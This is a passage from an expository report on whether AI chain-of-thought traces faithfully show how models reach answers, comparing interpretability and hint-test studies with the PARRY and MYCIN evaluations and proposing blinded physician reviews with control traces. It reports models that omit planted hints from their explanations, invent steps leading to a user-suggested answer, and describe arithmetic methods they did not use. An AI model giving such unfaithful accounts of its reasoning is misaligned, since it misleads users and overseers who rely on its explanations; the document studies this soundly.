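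Expressions of second thoughts are a modest sign of real uncertainty. *Reasoning Theater* states in its abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts, but its figures for DeepSeek-R1 on the easier questions show a weaker pattern. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations made up about 2.0% of steps when the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% when it wasn't. They also didn't reliably occur at the moment the probe's prediction changed.

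### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A probe can show that an answer is present but not how the model worked it out. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an attempt to follow the calculation itself in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, it used two paths at once, one to estimate the sum and the other to work out its last digit. Together, these results give 95, the only number in the nineties that ends in 5.

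When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. Almost any adult would endorse the model's explanation as the way they were taught to add, and the method is correct, but the model didn't use it.

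The explanation came after the answer, so the example is better evidence about explanations given on request than about chains of thought. The researchers also used the same methods to confirm some written reasoning. When Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, they could see it computing the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, as it had written. But when it was asked for the cosine of a large number and the user suggested an answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the suggestion and invented steps that led there.

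Researchers can test whether a model uses an intermediate step by altering that step and checking whether the answer changes. In one experiment, a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas first represented Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered Sacramento. An equivalent test in the young man's case would be to suppress the model's representation of meningitis and see whether it still recommended antibiotics.

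Nobody can yet routinely check a long chain of thought against the model's computation. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the computation, and that understanding the result took a few hours even for prompts of a few dozen words. In *A geometric calculator*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes another case like the addition example. To find the month six months after August, the model Llama 3.1 8B turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts that to February before it writes any tokens.

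### Tasks that need written steps

In much of this evidence, the model could have reached its answer without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that this makes chains of thought look worse than they are. METR gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them to solve unaided, along with a clue to the answer, so a model that got the problem right had almost certainly used the clue.

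Some clues stated the answer, while others took work to solve, such as a programmer's note that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR measured how often each model could solve a clue without a chain of thought. Among 21,272 traces that used clues the model could hardly ever solve that way, METR found only three that were plausibly unfaithful. Du and colleagues mention that Emmons and colleagues (2025) also found reasoning to be more faithful when a model needs it to perform well.

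METR's result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. A trace passes if it either acknowledges the clue or shows every major step in working it out. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and a model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The trace passes because it shows the arithmetic, even though the dream is made up. Under a strict definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, traces weren't reliably faithful even for complex clues. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get models to use the clues consistently, and this prompt may have led the models to mention the clues more often.

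The relaxed definition gives the physician some assurance that a model which needed to work through several steps has shown them, but little insight into why it took that route. It also helps in choosing which cases to show her. The 24-year-old with a stiff neck is close to a recall question, the sort of case where a trace is least likely to matter and an expert will most readily approve of it. A tester can check this by asking the model for a diagnosis with no written reasoning. If the model still names bacterial meningitis every time, it didn't need the trace. The woman on steroids may be a better case, provided that the model gets her diagnosis wrong without written steps and right with them.

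### When the reviewer sees only a summary

Most of the experiments on full chains of thought used models with downloadable parameters. According to their developer guides, Anthropic and OpenAI show customers at most a summary of the model's reasoning, so a reviewer can't assume that findings about full chains apply to what she reads. If a hint were mentioned in 75% of chains and the summaries kept 80% of those mentions, she would see it in only 60% of cases. A summary could also omit false starts that made the original reasoning look less like a textbook.

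The medical results need a similar caution. Afolabi and colleagues asked their three commercial models to write out reasons with their answers, and checked those reasons for mentions of the hint. Any private reasoning that came first might have mentioned the hint, but that doesn't help someone who wants to know what influenced a diagnosis, because the explanation they see still left the hint out.

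A hospital with ordinary access to a commercial model can plant hints, change findings in a case, and ask the model to answer without reasoning. It can't probe the model's internal activations or restart the model partway through a chain of thought it never sees. For those tests, it would need the developer's help or a model it can run itself.

METR found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of the clues METR planted more than 85% of the time without special prompting, and reported that Anthropic had a similar problem when it evaluated Claude Opus 4. A model that ignores planted clues is safer in one respect, but it leaves testers with few cases to score. Its written reasoning could still omit things that do influence it, such as a patient's drowsiness.

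OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes a test that doesn't rely on hints and uses experts for something more useful than approving a trace. The testers choose problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that requires a particular theorem. Human experts list the possible routes, and the testers check whether someone reading the model's reasoning can tell which route it took. Few diagnoses are constrained enough for this test, but choosing an antibiotic for a patient with several allergies and failing kidneys might be, since a physician could list in advance every line of reasoning that leads to a safe drug.

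## Setting up an expert review: blinding, human comparisons and deliberately bad controls

A hospital that can't examine a model's computation will probably still ask physicians to read its traces. The strength of their approval as evidence depends on how the hospital sets up the review, and above all on whether a trace produced by the wrong process could have failed. Two groups at Stanford University faced this problem in the 1970s. One asked psychiatrists to compare a computer program with paranoid patients, and the other asked infectious-disease specialists to judge MYCIN's prescriptions.

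### Psychiatrists interview a program

PARRY was a program that played the part of a paranoid patient in a psychiatric interview. Its creator, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, intended it as an explanation of paranoia as well as an imitation. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients…* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes how it worked. PARRY searched each sentence the interviewer typed for patterns it classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult raised a variable called anger, a physical threat raised one called fear, and either raised a third called mistrust. The program then picked a ready-made reply from a list that suited the levels of the three variables. A strong version had delusions about the Mafia, while a weak version was only suspicious.

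*Validation* (1974), Colby's draft chapter on the tests, reports that eight psychiatrists each used a teletype to interview PARRY and a hospital patient whom the staff had diagnosed as paranoid. Nobody told the psychiatrists until afterwards that one of the patients might be a program. After each reply, they rated how paranoid it was from 0 to 9 and explained the rating aloud on tape.

One psychiatrist's comments show how much an expert can read into a canned reply. PARRY had mentioned the underworld, and when the psychiatrist asked what it meant, it replied, "Shouldn't I be?" The reply made no sense, but the psychiatrist decided that the question hadn't worked very well. PARRY then asked what information the psychiatrist had on the underworld, which the psychiatrist called "evasiveness about my evasiveness" and thought characteristic of paranoia. When later asked about avoiding the underworld,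 PARRY said that no one had any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist recognised a non sequitur but suggested that the patient had become too defensive to answer directly, although a simpler explanation was that the program had picked a reply that didn't fit the question.

Another psychiatrist noticed a real difference between PARRY and a human patient but misinterpreted it. While interviewing the human after PARRY, the psychiatrist remarked that there was at least "a certain amount of appropriateness" to the answer compared with the previous patient. The psychiatrist nevertheless thought that the human seemed "somewhat like a put-on".

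Psychiatrists expect paranoid patients to be guarded and evasive, so they could explain almost any bad reply as a symptom. A physician reading a model's reasoning trace can be similarly generous and assume that a missing step was too obvious to write down.

Colby also sent transcripts to 105 other psychiatrists, 33 of whom returned usable ratings. Each received an interview with PARRY, one with a paranoid patient and one with a patient who was not paranoid. The last was a control, in case psychiatrists would see paranoia in any typed interview. They gave it almost nothing but zeros, so their ratings did depend on what the transcript contained.

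In 41 comparisons by both groups of psychiatrists, the patient received the higher final rating 20 times and PARRY 15 times, with six ties. Colby took this as evidence that PARRY was a successful simulation. But the near-even split came partly from combining results for two versions of PARRY. Psychiatrists rated the strong version as more paranoid than the patients and the weak version as less paranoid. A hospital could make the same mistake by averaging ratings of one model that jumps to conclusions and another that never commits to one.

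Colby used only three patients for the human comparison, and one of them took part six times, so the psychiatrists were mostly comparing PARRY with a single person.

### A test that random replies could pass

Colby and Hilf then asked what Colby called the machine question. They sent pairs of transcripts to 100 psychiatrists, explained that one interview was with a patient and one with a program, and asked which was which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. Colby and Hilf asked the same of 100 computer scientists, who might be better at spotting a program, and 32 of the 67 who replied were right. Both groups did about as well as they would have by guessing.

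With only 41 replies, though, the 95% confidence interval for the psychiatrists ran from about 36% to 66%, so as many as two-thirds of all psychiatrists might have been able to tell PARRY from a human patient. Colby and Hilf also admitted that PARRY would fail a stricter test in which experts in both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews themselves.

The most useful test was of RANDOM-PARRY, a program Colby deliberately made worse by having it choose PARRY's replies at random, whatever the interviewer had typed. He sent transcripts of its interviews, paired with patients' interviews, to 200 psychiatrists. Of the 69 who answered the question about which interview was with the machine, 34 were right, or about half. Colby wrote that when a random model passes, "it strongly suggests the test is weak."

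The result undermines the machine question more than that remark suggests. Colby's explanation of paranoia was the way PARRY detected malice and adjusted its fear, anger and mistrust. RANDOM-PARRY's replies didn't depend on any of this, yet psychiatrists still couldn't pick out the program. Their failure to pick out PARRY therefore couldn't be evidence for Colby's explanation.

More specific questions did reveal differences. Colby approached another 400 psychiatrists and had each judge rate the replies on four of twelve dimensions. PARRY scored significantly higher than the patients on failure to understand language, thought disorder, bizarreness, anger, mistrust and suspiciousness. The patients scored higher on delusions. PARRY and the patients didn't differ significantly on fear, ideas of reference (a belief that unrelated events are about oneself), organic brain syndrome, depression or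 mania. The results for depression and mania mean little, because the psychiatrists didn't significantly agree with one another about either.

RANDOM-PARRY also scored higher than the patients on failure to understand language, thought disorder and bizarreness, and the ordinary PARRY scored between the two. These ratings could therefore distinguish a bad simulation from a better one, which the machine question could not. Colby also learned from them what to work on next, starting with PARRY's grasp of language.

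*Validation* reports 94% agreement in judgements of paranoia in these typed interviews. But psychiatrists could agree closely about how paranoid an interviewee was and still not know whether it was a person. A panel of physicians could likewise agree in approving a trace without knowing whether the AI reasons as they do.

Colby and Hilf had written that a successful simulation provides a theoretical explanation of the processes it simulates. Colby (1981) was more careful in *Modeling a paranoid mind*. He considered the simulation successful "at the input-output level of functional equivalence" and discussed equivalence of the underlying structure as a further issue.

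### MYCIN before and after blinding

MYCIN's builders wanted a formal evaluation because they thought anecdotal praise was inadequate. *The Problem of Evaluation* describes the three studies that followed. In the first, five infectious-disease physicians at Stanford reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with bacteria in the blood, and the program's approval rating was just under 75%. For the second, the team improved the rules and recruited ten evaluators, half of them from outside Stanford. Approval was again about 75%.

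The team found this discouraging, since it had wanted a majority of experts to approve the advice in at least 90% of cases before anyone used the program on patients. But it did not know whether a human could do that well. The evaluators also knew they were judging a computer, and some seemed stricter with it than they would have been with a colleague. One objected that the computer lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

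In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) report the third study, which dealt with both problems. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods selected ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford (five faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student) prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment the patient had received was the tenth prescription for each case.

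Eight specialists from other institutions then assessed the prescriptions. They first recorded the treatment they would have chosen, then classed each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The prescriptions came in random order and in a standard format, and the specialists didn't know that one of the prescribers was a program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable (out of 80) | Cases in which most evaluators approved (out of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable cause |
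|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5–62.5% | 3–5 | 0–1 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Physicians who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. This result supports calling its advice comparable to the specialists', but not better. The student's low score matters as much as MYCIN's high one, because it shows that the evaluators could tell good prescribing from poor. RANDOM-PARRY had shown that asking judges to identify the machine did not separate good models from poor ones in this way.

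The treating physicians' prescriptions show why the evaluators' opinions were needed as well as the laboratory results. The physicians covered every treatable cause, but often because they prescribed several broad-acting antibiotics. In six cases they gave two or three drugs when one or none would have been enough.

The earlier 75% was the share of cases in which a majority of experts approved, so it is comparable to MYCIN's 70% in the third study, not its 65%. Even that comparison is weak evidence about the effect of blinding, because the diseases, cases and evaluators also changed. The more important finding is that the faculty specialists averaged only 44% on the same majority-approval measure.

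*The Problem of Evaluation* puts the faculty's rating from other experts at 70–80% at best, in a passage based on the writing of Edward Shortliffe, who designed the first MYCIN study. In the published table, the highest faculty scores were only 62.5% of ratings and 50% of cases. The 70–80% figure may come from a later analysis of how the outside evaluators rated one another's choices, which averaged 69.9%. Both sets of figures support the point that 90% was an unrealistic target, but the table is the better guide to how the Stanford specialists scored.

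All these numbers concern prescriptions. The highest-rated prescriber in a carefully blinded study was the program whose exhaustive search Clancey and Letsinger thought quite unlike human reasoning. To learn about reasoning, a review has to show experts the reasoning in some form and test whether they can tell one process from another.

### What disagreement does to the standard

In three cases, MYCIN did not get approval from a majority of the evaluators. In one of them, the patient had meningococcal meningitis and MYCIN prescribed penicillin. Four evaluators had also chosen penicillin. The other four wanted to add a second antibiotic until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rated penicillin alone as not acceptable. MYCIN could therefore have satisfied only one of the two groups.

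Such splits were common. Reed Letsinger reanalysed the data in 1979 and found that, on average, two evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59.1% of the time. Two people who each accepted half the prescriptions at random would agree 50% of the time. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, neither side had a two-thirds majority. Letsinger checked whether a few strange cases, differences in strictness or rival schools of thought explained the disagreement, but none accounted for much of it.

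Disagreement of this kind pushes every score towards the middle. If the evaluators had tossed coins, the student and the best specialist would each have received about 40 approvals out of 80 on average, and the study couldn't have told them apart. Disagreement also lowers the highest score anyone can reach. If physicians say "that is how I would think about it" for 60% of a model's traces, the hospital needs to know how often they say it for each other's traces.

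The evaluators weren't always consistent with themselves either. In 15 instances they rejected a prescription identical to their own, and in 22 they gave different ratings to identical treatments. This is probably because the forms also listed doses, which the evaluators were supposed to ignore when judging the choice of drug but apparently didn't always.

O'Keefe and O'Leary call this kind of study a Turing test. An outside expert compares a system's output with that of human experts, ideally without knowing which is which. They mention a similar study of ONCOCIN, a program that advised on chemotherapy, and report that both programs came reasonably close to the Stanford experts. They consider the method the best for many expert systems, especially where experts differ, but it takes so much expert time that developers usually use it once, shortly before release. They add that it can cover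 a system's line of reasoning if the human experts also put theirs into words. The following steps apply this method to a language model's traces.

### Record the physician's reasoning before she reads

The physician should think aloud about each case and commit to a diagnosis before she sees any trace. The MYCIN evaluators were similarly meant to record their own treatment before turning the page to the ten prescriptions, but nothing stopped them from looking ahead.

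When Letsinger scored the evaluators' own choices as if they were additional prescriptions, half of the evaluators did better than every original prescriber, even though three of the Stanford specialists among the prescribers were qualified to be evaluators themselves. *The Problem of Evaluation* suggests that the list of prescriptions may have jogged the evaluators' memories.

O'Keefe and O'Leary describe a more direct demonstration with an auditing program called EDP-XPERT. Auditors estimated how far a company could rely on its computer controls, then saw the program's estimates and could revise their own. In a test with fairly junior specialists, a significant number changed their answers.

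Recording physicians as they think aloud takes a lot of time. If six physicians spend ten minutes on each of 20 cases, that takes 20 hours of their time. If each recording takes an hour to transcribe and mark up, someone else has to spend another 120 hours. The hospital could reduce the time needed by recording only some of the cases.

If physicians read the AI's reasoning trace before describing their own reasoning, their accounts will tend to follow it. A hospital can check for this by having half of the physicians describe their reasoning before reading the trace and half afterwards. If the second group's accounts are closer to the trace, reading it probably influenced them.

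### Hide the source and use a common format

Reviewers who know that a computer wrote something may expect too much or too little of it, and O'Keefe and O'Leary say that expecting too much is more common. They may also mark down an expert from a rival school of thought. Yu and colleagues could hide the source of a prescription fairly easily, because it consisted of drugs and doses. The source of a piece of reasoning is harder to hide, because a physician thinking aloud hesitates, uses abbreviations and goes back to things she forgot, whereas a model's trace may be written in tidy paragraphs.

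Someone therefore has to rewrite the human and machine reasoning in a common format. This is slow and can create the resemblance that the review is supposed to test. An editor who removes a physician's false starts and puts her findings in order makes her reasoning look like a textbook's. The editor should apply the same written rules to every text, keep the steps in their original order and, if possible, not know where each text came from. If physicians will see only a summary of the model's chain of thought, they should see the same kind of summary of the human transcripts.

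In the PARRY tests, the program and the patients were interviewed under different conditions. An assistant corrected the psychiatrists' typing errors before their questions reached the program, which was very sensitive to misspellings, but nobody corrected the questions sent to patients. Colby sometimes typed the replies of patients who couldn't type.

After the physicians have rated all the traces, the hospital can check the blinding by asking them which traces came from a model. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed and their ratings may reflect their opinion of computers. Comments about what computers can't know are another sign of this. If the physicians do no better than chance, the blinding has probably worked, but that is no reason to think the model reasons like a physician.

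### Add traces whose origin is known

RANDOM-PARRY was valuable because Colby knew in advance that it was a bad model of paranoia. A review of traces likewise needs control traces, for which the organisers already know how each trace relates to the process behind it.

| Control trace | In the case of the 24-year-old man | What frequent approval of it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| A human's real protocol | Another specialist's thinking aloud, in the common format | Physicians recognise one another's reasoning, which sets a realistic target for the model |
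| A textbook account | The standard approach to fever with a stiff neck, applied to his findings | Physicians may be approving what they teach |
| A fluent trace attached to another process | A program diagnoses bacterial meningitis whenever a case mentions a stiff neck, and a writer who knows only the answer adds the reasoning | Physicians can't tell from the text what produced the diagnosis |
| A trace with a key step altered | The headache replaces the rapid onset and drowsiness as the reason to suspect bacteria | Physicians aren't checking whether each reason supports its conclusion |

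The altered trace is the easiest to catch, because viral meningitis causes headaches too. The trace attached to the one-rule program is much harder to catch because nothing in the text would reveal the rule, and physicians will probably approve of it often. That approval rate measures how often physicians approve a trace based on correct medicine and good writing alone.

Suppose physicians say that 80% of the model's traces match how they would think. If they say the same of 85% of the human protocols but only 30% of the traces attached to the one-rule program, they are responding to some difference between the model's traces and the one-rule traces. That difference could still be one of style or medical content, so the writer should match those as closely as possible. If they approve of 78% of the one-rule traces, the hospital can learn almost nothing from the model's 80% about how the model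 reaches its answers.

These controls multiply the amount of reading. With 20 cases and five traces for each, a physician who takes five minutes per trace needs more than eight hours. Each MYCIN evaluator had to rate 100 prescriptions, and Yu and colleagues said they used only ten cases because of the time this took. The hospital can divide the traces among its physicians, which also lets it avoid giving anyone both the original and the altered version of the same trace. A few exact duplicates are worth including, because the way the MYCIN evaluators treated identical prescriptions revealed a flaw in the forms.

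The organisers should tell physicians that some traces contain deliberate errors, and should keep those traces out of real patients' records. After the review, they can explain which traces they altered, as Colby did with the psychiatrists who had rated his transcripts.

A review without controls produces an approval rate with nothing to compare it to. After its first two studies, the MYCIN team knew that experts approved about 75% of the program's advice, but not whether that was a good rate.

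### Ask about particular features of the reasoning

The hospital can ask the physician which finding most made her suspect bacteria, when she first thought of meningitis, and what she would have considered that the trace leaves out. These questions are more specific than "Would you think about it this way?", which, like the machine question, prompts an overall impression. For the 78-year-old woman on steroids, the hospital could ask how much the patient's freely moving neck reassured the physician. It can then compare the physician's answers with both the trace and her own recording.

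Extra questions lengthen the form and can slow the review. Some evaluators in MYCIN's second study took more than a year to return their booklets, even though the team paid them a small fee. The third study used a shorter checklist and finished in less than half the time. Colby kept the form short by giving each psychiatrist only four of the twelve dimensions. Extra questions can also distract experts from the main one, as the doses on the MYCIN forms showed.

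A small trial run helps find questions that physicians answer inconsistently. If two physicians reading the same trace disagree about whether it includes enough alternatives, their ratings can't show whether the model differs from a human in that respect.

If reviewers give only an overall verdict, the organisers can't tell what in the trace matched the reviewers' own reasoning. Physicians might approve of a trace because it recommends antibiotics quickly, or because it mentions every finding they would mention. Only the second reason has much to do with how the model reasons, and even then the model may list those findings because it learned to write that way.

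### Use outside experts and let someone else choose the cases

Critics of MYCIN's first study pointed out that its evaluators came from Stanford, where the team had built the program. Prescribing habits and the drugs that work against local bacteria differ between regions, so these physicians might have been approving Stanford's customs. The third study used specialists from elsewhere who had published on meningitis. A review of a language model should also exclude physicians who wrote or graded answers for the model's training, because they may be recognising their own work.

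Outside experts cost money and are slow to recruit, and those who agree to take part may not be typical. Only 41 of the 100 psychiatrists Colby and Hilf approached answered the machine question, and only 69 of 200 answered it for RANDOM-PARRY. But if approval falls sharply when physicians at another hospital read the same traces, the first panel was probably too close to the model or to local practice.

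The people who built the model shouldn't choose the cases. The physician who selected MYCIN's cases had to include at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis, and no more than three viral cases. O'Keefe and O'Leary warn that developers who invent cases are tempted to choose ones that suit the system's known strengths. They might give the reviewers twenty patients like the 24-year-old man and none like the woman on steroids.

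### Decide in advance what would count as failure

Colby did this for part of his work. He wrote that he could have made no claim for PARRY if psychiatrists hadn't considered it paranoid, or if their ratings hadn't differed between the strong and weak versions. On the machine question, however, PARRY succeeded if the judges failed to find a difference. Judges can fail because the imitation is good, but also because there are too few of them or they aren't paying attention.

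A small panel gives only an imprecise estimate of how often experts can tell a model's reasoning from a human's. If 12 physicians each judge one pair of traces and six correctly identify the model's, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 79%. It takes roughly 100 independent judgements to narrow this to ten percentage points either side of the estimate. Ten judgements from each of ten physicians would give a less precise estimate than that, because each physician's judgements tend to resemble one another.

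O'Keefe and O'Leary describe a statistical test in which a system is presumed valid unless the evidence shows otherwise. They also report that Hilden and Habbema objected to this, because they thought developers should have to prove that a system is good. Hilden and Habbema are right when the claim is about human-like reasoning, because otherwise the easiest way to support the claim would be to run a review too weak to refute it.

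How strict the review should be depends on which mistake would do more harm. O'Keefe and O'Leary distinguish builder's risk, the chance of rejecting a valid system, from user's risk, the chance of accepting an invalid one. A hospital that wrongly rejects the claim that a model reasons the way humans do may waste time on further tests, while one that wrongly accepts it may trust the model with unusual patients, such as the woman on steroids, because it believes the model reasons as a human would.

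The MYCIN team's 90% target shows the danger of picking a number before measuring how humans score. A comparison is safer, so the hospital might require physicians to endorse the model's traces nearly as often as one another's, and at least 40 percentage points more often than the one-rule program's traces. It should also decide in advance that if physicians approve of most of the one-rule traces, the review has failed as a test of process, however well the model scores. Otherwise, after what may be months of work, the organisers are likely to report the model's approval rate anyway.

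## What current expert reviews of AI reasoning measure

In recent reviews of AI reasoning, experts often judge whether the steps are correct, whether the explanation is clear, or whether it mentions what an expert would consider important. A model can do well on all three without reasoning as the experts do, and the experts are rarely asked whether they would think about the case the same way.

Four projects from 2025 and 2026 illustrate the main approaches. T-FIX, the benchmark by Havaldar and colleagues, scores explanations against experts' criteria in seven tasks. For *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) had experts label the steps of engineering solutions. For *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) had physicians rate reasoning about rare diseases. *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Alignment Score, which measures how far a chain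 of thought is from one that people prefer. In the table, a norm is a standard of good reasoning chosen in advance.

| Project | Who or what judges the reasoning | What the judgement is about | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Havaldar and colleagues | A language model, using criteria that ten experts edited | Whether each claim fits the criteria | Agreement with a norm |
| Gull and colleagues | 15 engineering experts | Whether each step is right | Correctness |
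| Ajmal M. and colleagues | Physicians | Seven qualities, including the diagnosis and clear communication | Correctness and plausibility |
| Wang and colleagues | A formula | Distance from a preferred chain of thought | Agreement with a norm |

None of the four measures process alignment, because none compares what produced a model's text with how an expert reaches a conclusion.

### Comparing an explanation with a written standard

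The experts who worked on T-FIX were five surgeons and clinicians, three cosmologists and two psychologists. An OpenAI research tool searched the literature and drafted criteria for each task. The experts then removed, added and revised criteria until they agreed on the list. One criterion for sepsis is that patients over 65 are more susceptible to rapid progression.

GPT-5-mini, a language model, scores each explanation. It splits the explanation into separate claims, discards unsupported or irrelevant ones, and groups the rest by criterion. Each group matches its criterion completely (1 point), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). The explanation's score is the average over all its claims, with discarded claims counting as 0. An explanation with three complete matches, one partial match and one irrelevant claim would score (3 + 0.5 + 0) / 5 = 0.7.

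This score depends only on what the explanation mentions. If a model predicted sepsis from a patient's demeanour but wrote about age and temperature, it would score well. Havaldar and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate property, so they don't claim to detect this mismatch. But they also describe a high score as a sign that the model "thinks like an expert", which the score can't establish.

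People who weren't experts in the tasks did most of the numerical checks on the scoring. After the experts trained them, six of the paper's authors, all PhD students in machine learning, examined 35 explanations. They put the accuracy of GPT-5-mini's alignment labels at 0.923, but they agreed with one another only moderately, with a kappa of 0.405. The experts each reviewed 10 to 20 claims and mostly agreed with the labels. In the sepsis interviews, they also said that doctors in practice reason more flexibly than formal scoring systems allow. A model could therefore match the list closely and still reason differently from the doctors who approved it.

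The models' scores varied widely between tasks. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.2-Pro scored 0.901 on maps of matter in the universe and 0.425 on sepsis. Within tasks, the link between alignment and accuracy was mostly weak or statistically insignificant. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that today's best models do not appear to rely on expert reasoning, but the same result could also come from models that use the right features and give poor explanations.

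Wang and colleagues' Alignment Score measures how far a model's intermediate steps diverge in meaning from the steps in a whole chain of thought that people prefer. The score rises with accuracy and is highest on problems that require two linked steps. On longer problems, models diverge from the preferred chain mainly by going off topic and repeating themselves.

The score also correlates strongly with readability and coherence, so it is useful for finding bad explanations. But it could mislead anyone who used it to study how a model reaches its answer. If a model really did return to the young man's headache three times before settling on meningitis, a trace that recorded this would be further from a tidy reference than one that left it out.

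Clinical reviews often use the Revised-IDEA rubric. In *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, clinicians use it to rate how well junior doctors document their reasoning in hospital admission notes. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) applies an adapted version to the full thinking traces of 17 models. It leaves out the GPT-5 and Gemini models because they provide only summaries of their thinking. A trace can earn up to four points for its summary of the case and up to two each for its list of possible diagnoses, its explanation and the alternatives considered.

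The average score was 8.22 out of 10, well above the 6 that earlier researchers had proposed as a threshold for high-quality reasoning. Models with higher scores tended to be more accurate (*r* = 0.56), but there were exceptions. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, scored 8.90 but had a below-median accuracy of 56.4%. A trace scores well if it contains what a good note contains. A junior doctor could write an excellent note about the young man with the stiff neck even if a senior colleague had already told her the diagnosis.

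### Checking whether each step is right

Engineering solutions are easier to judge step by step than diagnoses, because many of the steps are calculations. EngTrace is a set of 150 templates, programs that generate problems with full reference solutions. For the expert study, five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, each answered 60 problems. Fifteen experts, three in each of five branches of engineering, labelled the 300 responses. They marked every step as correct, correct by an alternative route, incorrect or not a claim, and judged the final answer and the soundness of the reasoning.

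The experts agreed closely. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters, was 0.781 for steps and 0.966 for final answers. When the experts relabelled some responses without seeing their earlier labels, their agreement with themselves was 0.828, slightly higher than their agreement with one another on steps.

This is good evidence that the experts could tell right steps from wrong ones, but not that the models worked as the experts would have, because a step could pass even if no expert on the panel would have taken it. The automatic part of EngTrace is stricter, since it counts how many of the reference solution's intermediate values a response reaches. One correct solution got only one-third of the marks because it took a valid route that skipped two of those values.

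The experts' verdicts on soundness added little to their verdicts on the answers. When a response they considered sound was paired at random with one they considered unsound, the sound one had the better final answer about 97% of the time, counting ties as half. Unsound engineering may tend to produce wrong answers, but experts who can see that an answer is right may also be readier to approve of the reasoning. These figures don't show how much each explanation contributes. Gull and colleagues concluded that soundness verdicts were no use for comparing methods of evaluating reasoning, and relied on the labels for individual steps and intermediate values.

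*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that explanations of clinical answers were often less causally faithful when the answer was correct, meaning that the concepts they cited had less influence on the answer. If physicians are also more likely to approve of an explanation when the diagnosis is right, they will tend to endorse the explanations that reveal least about how the model reached its answer.

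The prompt can explain part of a solution's resemblance to an engineer's work. EngTrace's standard prompt describes the model as an expert engineer and specifies headings such as "Given", "Find" and "Solution". EngTrace's automatic checks exclude any reasoning that a model returns separately from the solution, so a model could try several methods there and then write up the one that worked.

### Physicians' ratings of clinical explanations

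Ajmal M. and colleagues tested how well two models, GPT-4o-mini and a medical model called HuatuoGPT-o1, reason when given less information. Clinicians chose 40 rare cases and prepared five versions of each, from the full case description to one without its main diagnostic clues. Physicians gave the models' reasoning 5,600 scores. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.802.

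Ratings of plausibility and correctness can differ widely. On the versions with the fewest clues, GPT-4o-mini's explanations scored 0.881 out of 1 for communication, while diagnostic precision was 0.453. A review of clarity alone would have missed the low precision.

Some traces also contained the right diagnosis when the final answer didn't. In one case, HuatuoGPT-o1's trace included signs of a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but its answer named a blockage in the first part of the intestine. AI judges that had been given the correct diagnosis gave the response full marks, while the physicians gave it zero. The four AI judges passed between 48% and 100% of the responses that the physicians had failed. This supports using physicians, but it can't show how many failures they missed, because the set included only responses they had scored low.

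Other reviews show that experts can agree about an explanation's quality without saying much about the process behind it. In *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, three senior orthopaedic specialists rated explanations about patients with low back pain without knowing which model had written them. Of the five qualities rated, they agreed most about "trust and satisfaction" (intraclass correlations of 0.943 and 0.952 for the two models), which reflects the specialist's own reaction more than it does the model.

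Raters agreed less when they judged reasoning more directly. *Punching Above Its Weight* compares DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o1 on questions about pancreatic cancer. Kappa was 0.813 for ratings of the responses' accuracy, coherence and safety, but 0.624 for ratings of the reasoning's logical coherence and error handling. Raters gave full marks for reasoning to 75% of DeepSeek-R1's responses and 5% of o1's. OpenAI does not expose o1's raw reasoning, so some of that gap may come from what each company chose to display.

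Afolabi and colleagues ran hint tests and found that models often did not disclose what had influenced them. They also had five physicians evaluate answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians rated the answers for logical consistency, accuracy, completeness, appropriate urgency and potential harm, and flagged invented facts. Afolabi and colleagues describe these ratings as measures of faithfulness. The questions are sensible ones for a physician, but she could answer them all without knowing how the model arrived at its advice, so the hint tests are much better evidence of the model's reasoning.

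*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* draws a stronger conclusion from similar evidence. To score well for reasoning, a model had to cite the relevant patient data and closely match an expert panel's reasoning. Across 3,033 combinations of case and model, the reasoning and diagnosis scores never differed by three points or more. The paper concludes that this rules out superficial pattern matching, but pattern matching could produce the same result. A model could recognise meningitis that way and then write the standard justification for it, and both scores would be high. If it recognised the wrong illness and justified that, both would be low.

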